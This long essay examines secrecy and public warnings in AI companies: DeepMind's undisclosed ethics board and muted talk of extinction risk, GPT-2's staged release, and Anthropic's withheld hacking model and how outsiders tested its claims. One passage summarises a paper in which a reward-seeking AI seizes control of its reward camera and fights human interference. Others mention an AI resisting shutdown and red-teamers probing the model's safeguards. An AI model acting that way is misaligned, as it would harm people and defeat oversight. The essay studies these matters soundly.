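Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained in his essay *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot. His concern was distortion, whereas the organisers' stated reason was candour. The two are hard to separate in practice, because people speak less freely when they expect the press to distort what they say.

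The conference's participants backed an open letter and a list of research priorities, and within two weeks Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. But the letter was mildly worded. It called on researchers to make AI systems robust and beneficial and to avoid "potential pitfalls". It didn't mention extinction, so someone who thought biased loan decisions were the worst pitfall could have signed it.

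Both meetings kept the discussion private while publishing the names of the participants and some of the conclusions. DeepMind withheld much more.

### The board that Google promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The public learned about the board from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a legal agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

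In January 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Hassabis who was on DeepMind's ethics board. Hassabis said that the company was still convening the board and that it included top professors in fields such as machine learning and neuroscience. He said the names were confidential, though the company might eventually release them. He thought confidentiality was especially important at this early stage, when there was no real technology to oversee. He said that DeepMind was teaching computers to play Pong and that any real issues were perhaps five or ten years away.

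Suleyman went further at a London conference that June, saying DeepMind would publish the names, though he added that this wasn't all that mattered. When someone in the audience asked what gave Google the right to choose the board without public oversight, he said he completely agreed and had made the same point to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Google never published the names. In January 2017 the Guardian reported that it had asked about the board repeatedly for three years and still couldn't establish whether the board had met.

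Preventing misuse doesn't explain any of this secrecy. A list of professors would not help anyone build a weapon, and if the technology was as harmless as Pong, an attacker had nothing to learn from it. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for keeping the board's discussions private, since members might hear about unpublished research, but it doesn't explain withholding their names. Neither does a wish to let members speak candidly, since the 2009 panel talked in private and still published the names of all 25 members.

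A stronger defence is that naming members exposes them to pressure. In March 2019, Google announced a separate, company-wide advisory council on AI with eight named members. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. Anyone setting up an ethics board would reasonably want to avoid that. But the employees were objecting to Google's choice of overseer, and the man in Suleyman's audience had wanted the public to be able to do the same.

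### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted a meeting of a DeepMind safety board in August 2015 at the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX, according to *Ego, Fear and Money*, a December 2023 New York Times article by Cade Metz and colleagues. The others present included DeepMind's founders, Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. This group was rather different from the professors Hassabis had described, though some academics may have been there too.

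Suleyman gave a presentation on the public's likely reaction to AI, warning that people who lost their jobs would blame Google and that the company might have to share its wealth with them, for example through a basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. The group reached no agreement. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson calls the group a "safety council" and says it never met again. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk left thinking the council was worthless and that Google did not intend to accept limits on its power.

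In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, and Hoffman was among its backers. The failed meeting was at most part of the reason. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had emailed Musk that May to suggest that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first. But the meeting did give Musk a reason to leave, and he might have had a reason to stay if Google's leaders had accepted some outside control.

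The secrecy also failed to protect Google commercially, because within four months two of the people it had trusted with a view of DeepMind's plans were funding a competitor. If Google had published the board's membership, somebody might well have asked why it had invited an investor as restless as Musk, and what would happen if he set up his own laboratory.

Probably the worst effect of the secrecy was that outsiders kept hearing that DeepMind had an ethics board. A company gains some public trust by promising an overseer, but nobody can tell when the overseer stops working. In late 2015, Google could have published two sentences saying that the safety board had met once without reaching agreement and that no further meeting was planned. This would have been embarrassing, but it would have given nothing to an attacker and very little to a rival.

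### The health reviewers

DeepMind took almost the opposite approach to its health work. It was developing Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's kidneys might be failing. Its partner, the Royal Free hospital trust in London, had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers and published their names. The reviewers included Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. They could speak publicly about what they found, had a budget for hiring their own experts, and published an annual report.

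In its first report, in July 2017, the panel criticised DeepMind for not engaging enough with patients and the public. In its second, a year later, it questioned how independent the company was from Google and raised concerns about the power DeepMind might gain over hospitals. Five months after that, Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and it disbanded the panel.

The panel also had weaknesses. Journalists, not the reviewers, had revealed how much patient data the hospital was sharing, and Britain's data protection regulator ruled the arrangement unlawful. The reviewers also couldn't stop Google from abolishing the panel. But the abolition was public knowledge, and critics could cite the question about independence that the reviewers had published. Critics had nothing similar to cite when the safety board stopped meeting in 2015.

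An app for kidney patients is much easier to discuss in public than AGI. A reviewer who explains how hospitals share data gives competitors little help, whereas a member of DeepMind's ethics board might have had to explain which research directions looked promising. That difference justifies some private discussion, but not concealing whether the board met.

Google can still reorganize its internal oversight as it likes. In 2026 it moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, and critics feared the team would lose independence and access to information (Blueprint for Free Speech, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*).

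### Vishal Maini's account

In September 2026, people were arguing online about whether staff at AI companies should say in public that AI might kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covers the argument, which began at Anthropic. Vishal Maini, a former member of DeepMind's communications staff, then said that DeepMind had once barred public discussion of extinction risk.

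Maini was in a good position to know, because communications staff brief people before interviews and would be the ones applying such a rule. He also gave his account under his own name, unlike most people who describe a gap between private and public talk. But he is one person recalling the practice of a company he had left. People also often call strong advice a "rule", though the difference may not matter much to an employee who wants to keep their job.

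The rule may not yet have applied in 2011, when DeepMind had little need of a communications department. That year Legg answered questions for LessWrong, the forum where the later dispute over silent staff took place, in terms that such a department would find hard to approve. Asked about the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he said he didn't know, maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he doubted anybody had a good estimate. He also ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

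In November 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team posted on a specialist forum about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. In May 2023, the company's chief executive signed a public warning about extinction. If DeepMind did strictly ban talk of extinction, the ban was therefore most likely in force sometime between Google's purchase of the company in 2014 and late 2022.

The rule can't have banned safety research. In 2016, for example, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University published a method for interrupting an AI system without teaching it to avoid interruption. Their paper deals with a machine that might resist being switched off, a central worry for people who fear extinction. Researchers could evidently publish the mathematics, but the rule would have kept them from saying plainly why anyone might need it.

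One episode from 2022 shows what the company may have been afraid of. Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of Oxford University and Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, published a paper in *AI Magazine* about advanced AI systems that learn from rewards. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and an AI system receives it as its reward.
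2. The system can't tell from its training whether its reward depends on the state of the world or only on what the camera sees, because the two have always matched.
3. A sufficiently capable system would test this, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera.
4. It would learn that only the camera matters. It would then try to control the camera permanently and to stop people from interfering, using as much energy and material as it could get.

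Under the paper's assumptions, people would probably lose that competition and die as a result. The authors argue that each assumption is plausible but could be wrong.

News coverage linked the paper to DeepMind because Hutter worked there. The company then distanced itself from the work, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, and declined to say whether it agreed with the conclusion. Hutter also held an honorary post at the Australian National University, so DeepMind's correction about who had done the work was reasonable. Its refusal to say whether it agreed is more revealing. DeepMind's co-founder had put the risk at between 5% and 50%, so the company could have said that it took the possibility seriously. The press office may simply have wanted to avoid more coverage.

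### DeepMind's later openness

The change came quickly. Hassabis and Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Consistent with Maini's account, the organisers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared it. Because leaders of rival companies signed together, no chief executive had to face the publicity alone.

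In April 2025 DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that DeepMind's researchers consider human-level AI plausible by 2030 and give risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. Some outside experts told her that AGI was too vague a concept, and its timing too uncertain, for anyone to evaluate such claims properly. The researchers divide harms into those caused by misuse, misaligned AI, honest mistakes, and interactions among many people and systems where no single one is at fault, and they concentrate on the first two. For harms less extreme than extinction, they wrote that society, not the company, should decide which ones count as severe.

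Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the calm tone strange. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, he imagined Ford publishing a paper in which it couldn't rule out that its cars might decide to run over crowds and called this a long-term research challenge. Clark works for a competitor that says similar things, so he was mocking the whole industry's situation as much as DeepMind. But he identified a real effect of careful wording. Readers can finish the paper without feeling that anything is wrong, even though it states the danger openly.

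By August 2025, DeepMind's head of communications, Amanda Carl Pratt, was describing public understanding of AGI as one of her team's priorities, in Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025). A year later Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer and a signatory of the 2023 statement, said that the odds of extinction were not zero, according to Fortune (2026). Staff also publicly disagree with more pessimistic people in their field. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Outsiders can dispute his view, which they couldn't do when the company wouldn't discuss the subject.

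This openness has limits. "Not zero" could mean one in a million or one in three. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped write DeepMind's public messages after ChatGPT's release and left in late 2025, told TIME that in his years working for technology companies he "only told half the story". His remark is weaker evidence about DeepMind than Maini's because it covers several employers and he now campaigns to restrain the industry. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind's London staff were increasingly frustrated by legal terms that forbid them to criticise the company.

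### What privacy gained and lost

Holding the Puerto Rico conference in private probably did some good. Before 2015, well-known AI researchers who worried aloud about extinction risked looking foolish, and the conference let them find out how many of their colleagues took the subject seriously. With television cameras present, the discussion might have been more cautious and fewer people might have signed the letter. The organisers limited the drawbacks of privacy by publishing the names, the letter and most of the talks soon afterwards.

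It is much harder to find a benefit from the secrecy around DeepMind's board. If privacy was meant to help powerful people reach an agreement, it didn't work in August 2015, although publicity might have made Schmidt and Page even less willing to concede. If it was meant to keep DeepMind's plans from competitors, Google undermined that by inviting two future backers of one. For several years, the secrecy did spare Google from explaining a broken promise.

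The rule that Maini describes is harder to judge. From 2014 to 2022, few politicians would have acted on a warning from DeepMind, and lurid headlines might have driven some researchers away from safety work. But the company was widely seen as the leading AI laboratory for much of that time. Students choosing a field, and officials deciding whether to hire anyone who understood AI, would have found it useful to know that its founders still took the risk of extinction seriously. The 2023 statement attracted worldwide attention and did DeepMind no obvious commercial harm, which suggests that the company had overestimated how much speaking publicly would hurt it, at least when its rivals spoke too. By then, though, ChatGPT had started a commercial race, and all the companies were less able to slow down than they would have been in 2016.

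## Public warnings about withheld models: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2, described how people might abuse it, and withheld the full model. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers. Unlike DeepMind in its quieter years, both companies told the public what worried them. But they were also asking people to trust claims that made their own work look impressive and that most people couldn't test without access to the models.

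### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

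A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and OpenAI released it in four steps:

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
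| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

This is called a staged release: a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and watches for misuse. It's unclear whether OpenAI planned this from the start. In February it promised only to discuss its decision again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revised position adopted in May.

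In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. Headlines conveyed little of this doubt. The Guardian's headline, "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators", fairly summarized what OpenAI had done, though the announcement didn't use those words. Metro misrepresented the announcement by telling readers that the AI was so powerful it had to be locked up for the good of humanity.

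Many researchers blamed OpenAI for the excitement. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative, with complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because the work was good, withholding the model inflated its reputation, and the company got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science.

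These complaints partly conflict. If other groups had models just as good, they hardly needed this one for their own research, though they did need it to check OpenAI's results. EFF, an American digital rights group, made a narrower criticism that seems harder to answer. It saw a risk in hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

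OpenAI eventually produced evidence in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which reported on nine months of looking for misuse. The researchers considered three types of abuser: amateurs, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. On public forums, they found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it. These people showed little technical understanding, and by mid-May there were fewer of them.

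Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted this talk on forums. If so, the warning was a small attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because it drew people's attention to a tool they might never have noticed. It doesn't seem to have done much damage, since those people lacked the skill to use the tool. But forum posts are good evidence only about amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

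Experiments by OpenAI's research partners gave better evidence of whether the fear had been reasonable. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a New York Times story and picked the most readable results. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real Times articles. A propagandist willing to do some editing could therefore have used the model. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed less from each other than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. This suggests that much of the ability to deceive was already public by August, so withholding the last version until November probably prevented little.

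By then others had built similar models. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a copy but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had struggled to find out how far such efforts had got, so it was hard to judge how long withholding its own model would delay the release of similar ones.

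Sceptics who thought the warning was hype could test the smallest GPT-2 from the first day, read samples from the largest by May, and run the largest themselves by November. The nine-month wait was inconvenient but not very long. In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to.

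### Two other kinds of secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had gone much further three months before GPT-2's debut. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. One reason was that insights into how to align AI might also help others build more powerful AI. Soares also believed researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to wonder whether each idea was safe to share.

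MIRI's secrecy was a precaution in case it discovered something dangerous, and it didn't claim to have a dangerous system. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it had any secret to keep. They could read its earlier papers and whatever it still published, but beyond that, donors and possible recruits had to rely on their opinion of the people involved.

In late 2020 Soares reported that the private research had largely failed, meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This is easy to believe because the admission didn't help MIRI. But outsiders couldn't tell what had gone wrong, or whether an early reader might have spotted the problem and saved the institute a couple of years.

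OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 was almost the opposite of its secrecy about GPT-2. Paying customers could use GPT-4 as soon as it launched in March 2023, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how OpenAI had assembled the data and trained it. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Emails that became public in 2024 show that OpenAI's founders had expected to share less as AI improved.

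Because people could use GPT-4, they could test its abilities without OpenAI's help, but they often couldn't explain the results. Horace He, a programmer, gave it easy problems from a programming contest. It solved all ten that were published before its training data ended and none of the ten recent ones. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 had seen the old answers, but outsiders couldn't confirm this without searching the training data, which OpenAI hadn't released.

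This kind of secrecy seems much less of a problem for public warnings, because a model's number of parameters does little to show whether it can help build a weapon. To find that out, people need to use the model or trust somebody who has.

### What Anthropic announced about Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It said it had no plans to make the model generally available and would first need safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

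Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It promised to report publicly within 90 days. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would also limit it to a small set of companies.

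Some independent observers supported the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others were suspicious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who suspected that Mythos was overhyped, because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or see what part humans had played in the results.

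On the day of the announcement, Anthropic published a system card and a long technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In the account, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they had run the model and gave some direct comparisons. In one, an earlier Claude model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but they withheld the details because more than 99% of its finds were still unfixed. They conceded that withholding the details made some claims difficult to verify.

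As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes for some of the secret software flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a document's fingerprint. Anyone who has the document can compute its hash, but nobody can recover the document from the hash or, in practice, write a different document with the same one. After the software's makers fix a flaw, Anthropic publishes the document describing it, and readers can check that its hash matches the one published earlier.

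A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April and didn't invent it later to support its story. It can't show how much help the model had, how many attempts failed, or whether an older model would have found the same flaw, which is roughly what the sceptic asked. Carlini and colleagues answered some of these questions in prose, but readers couldn't check the answers. For example, they reported that a search of one operating system took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

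### What outsiders could confirm

The best early check was *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute cautioned that the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the network had no human defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

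In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model might improve at only one.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch found some basis for this, because several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and some of the tests were too easy to separate strong models. But the version that Anthropic's partners received was considerably better.

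Epoch's notes show a weakness in this evidence. Much of the jump comes from four sets of tests. The AI Security Institute ran one, Anthropic built another, and the other two are academic benchmarks whose development Anthropic had supported. Support doesn't make a test unfair, and the results all point the same way. Still, the index of fifteen tests is less independent than it sounds, because only people Anthropic has approved can use the model.

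Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of that rise may reflect spending rather than a better model, because Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much money running it. Nobody had published a fair comparison, which would give both models the same budget and the same code.

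One small counterexample was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl may have had few flaws left, so this one case is weak evidence. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

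Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch's review partly supports him on this, since the public evidence neither shows a large lead nor rules one out. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and that almost none of the flaws had been fixed.

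In May, Anthropic wrote in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. The company explained, plausibly, that many maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects users, but it also hides a weak claim from scrutiny for months.

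Later checks weakened Anthropic's claim about the accuracy of the model's severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved such a rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers, who rated 51.3% of the flaws high or critical, compared with 91.5% for the model.

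The three samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the claim looks weaker the more independent the reviewers are. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's records disagreed, with 421 fixed flaws on its dashboard and 202 in its detailed list. Nothing in his analysis suggests that the danger was imaginary, and a company can exaggerate how much it has found and still be right that its model is dangerous.

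### How far to believe a warning without the model

A rough calculation shows how much an announcement alone can change a reader's estimate of a model's abilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is far better at hacking than its rivals. She also thinks a developer would announce the danger and withhold the model 90% of the time if it were that good, and 30% of the time, for the publicity, if it were ordinary. After the announcement, her odds that the model is far better are 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance.

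Suppose a government institute then tests the model, and that a far better model would pass 80% of the time and an ordinary one 10%. If the model passes, her odds rise eightfold to 24 to 1, or 96%. The numbers are invented, but an outside test can be much stronger evidence than a press release. If she thought developers with ordinary models made such announcements just as often as developers with far better ones, the announcement wouldn't change her odds. This is one way GPT-2 may have made later warnings harder to believe, at least for people who decided the warning about it had been hype.

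The test result is less reliable if the developer picks the testers, because testers who expect to lose access if they report bad results may keep those results to themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in staged releases. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over Glasswing's work, but Anthropic chose the partners in April. The British institute published the limits of its test, and curl's result was unflattering, which gives some reassurance that critics could still speak.

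Withholding a model is also more convincing if the developer gives something up by doing so. OpenAI gave up little in 2019, because it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell. Anthropic presumably gave up a good deal of revenue, but less than it might appear, because it planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once the credits ran out. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, since it limited subscribers' access to the model's successor in June for that reason.

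It is hard to gather evidence about the harm a model would cause while it is withheld. A test can show that a model can attack a network, but whether criminals would use it and whether defenders would cope depend on how people behave after a release. If the developer withholds the model and no wave of attacks follows, the developer can say that withholding it worked, and a critic can say that there was never any danger. The staged release of GPT-2 partly settled this question for that model, because OpenAI could see what people did with each version.

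### The general release in June

On 2 June 2026, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from no adequate safeguards to a public version in under three months, though Anthropic had still described the safeguards as undeveloped a week before the release.

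Anthropic's earlier post can be read charitably. It said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and those on Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. Separate AI systems watched for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic said that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. Even so, anyone who believed the statement of 2 June would have been badly misled about what was coming. Anthropic could have said that it was testing safeguards and might release a model within days. This would not have helped anyone misuse the model.

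Anthropic was more open about how the safeguards might fail. It disclosed that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal method of defeating them without finding one, but that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. It reserved Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, for approved partners.

Outsiders tested the claim about safeguards soon after the model's public release. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its restrictions. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

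This time the government warned of a danger and withheld the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. It argued that the finding was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. The company had nonetheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Outsiders also had to take these comparisons largely on trust, because Fable 5 was still switched off. The government lifted the order that day, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

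The release of Fable 5 can't show whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview, because the public version came with restrictions that the original lacked. But outsiders can check Anthropic's 2 June prediction that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. If they do, and successful attacks don't rise much, Anthropic's warning will look overstated. If attacks surge, the months of early access will look worthwhile, though mainly for the organisations that Anthropic let in.

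## Written statements quoted later in hearings and lawsuits

Anthropic's post of 2 June 2026 looked wrong within a week. People who hesitate to write about danger also have to consider that a senator or an opposing lawyer may read their words aloud long afterwards. This has happened to OpenAI's founders with a public essay, private emails and a personal journal. The writing did them less harm than a cautious employee might expect, and some of it helped them. Google trained its staff to leave fewer records, and judges criticised it for that.

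### Altman's essay in the Senate

Sam Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was writing about extinction and didn't mention jobs. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He argued that a machine wouldn't have to be evil to wipe people out. It could be pursuing some other goal, have a use for the resources people depend on, and kill them much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman couldn't say whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because it seemed distant.

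In May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, read him the sentence about humanity's existence, leaving out only an abbreviation, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and called that effect his own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared that concern.

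Altman answered only about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that it would eliminate some jobs but create much better ones. He neither accepted nor corrected Blumenthal's reading of the essay. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what his worst fear was.

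Given a second chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still didn't mention extinction, and "significant harm" could refer to anything from a rigged election to the end of the world.

Blumenthal quoted Altman's words accurately but made him sound less alarming than he was, whereas people usually worry that a quotation will do the opposite. Readers can spot the mistake from the next few paragraphs of the essay, but not from Altman's own testimony.

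The essay doesn't seem to have done Altman much harm either. Blumenthal told him he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls", and Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

Altman may have answered only the last part of a long question. He may also have wanted to avoid the headline that a plain correction would have produced. Two weeks later he joined his rivals in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. He was apparently less willing to raise that risk alone, with a senator who had just offered him an easier subject.

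Speaking instead of writing wouldn't have protected Altman. At a conference in 2015, he said "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Business Insider printed the remark, and *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) repeated it for people who worry about AI. Altman also said in the interview that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president, so he wasn't merely joking. But a reader who sees only the first remark can't tell, because, unlike the essay's warning, it has no argument around it.

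### The founders' private emails

Some of Altman's private writing from the same year is now public and can be compared with his essay. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the May 2015 email in which he suggested to Elon Musk that somebody should beat Google to advanced AI. Altman begins the email by wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Nothing in the email is more frightening than the essay. Only the remark about Google was new, so in this one case Altman had been open about the danger but had kept quiet about the competition.

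OpenAI's public and private statements differed more on openness. When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, emailed Musk about an article on the dangers of sharing AI research. According to the article, AI might improve very suddenly and safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI, in which case publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. In the email, to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

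OpenAI published this exchange itself. In February 2024 Musk sued the company, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. A few days later OpenAI (2024) posted the emails to show that Musk had accepted secrecy from the start. In the main text of the post, OpenAI replaced the least flattering part of co-founder Sutskever's sentence with an ellipsis. The full email, included further down, continued that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, for recruitment purposes.

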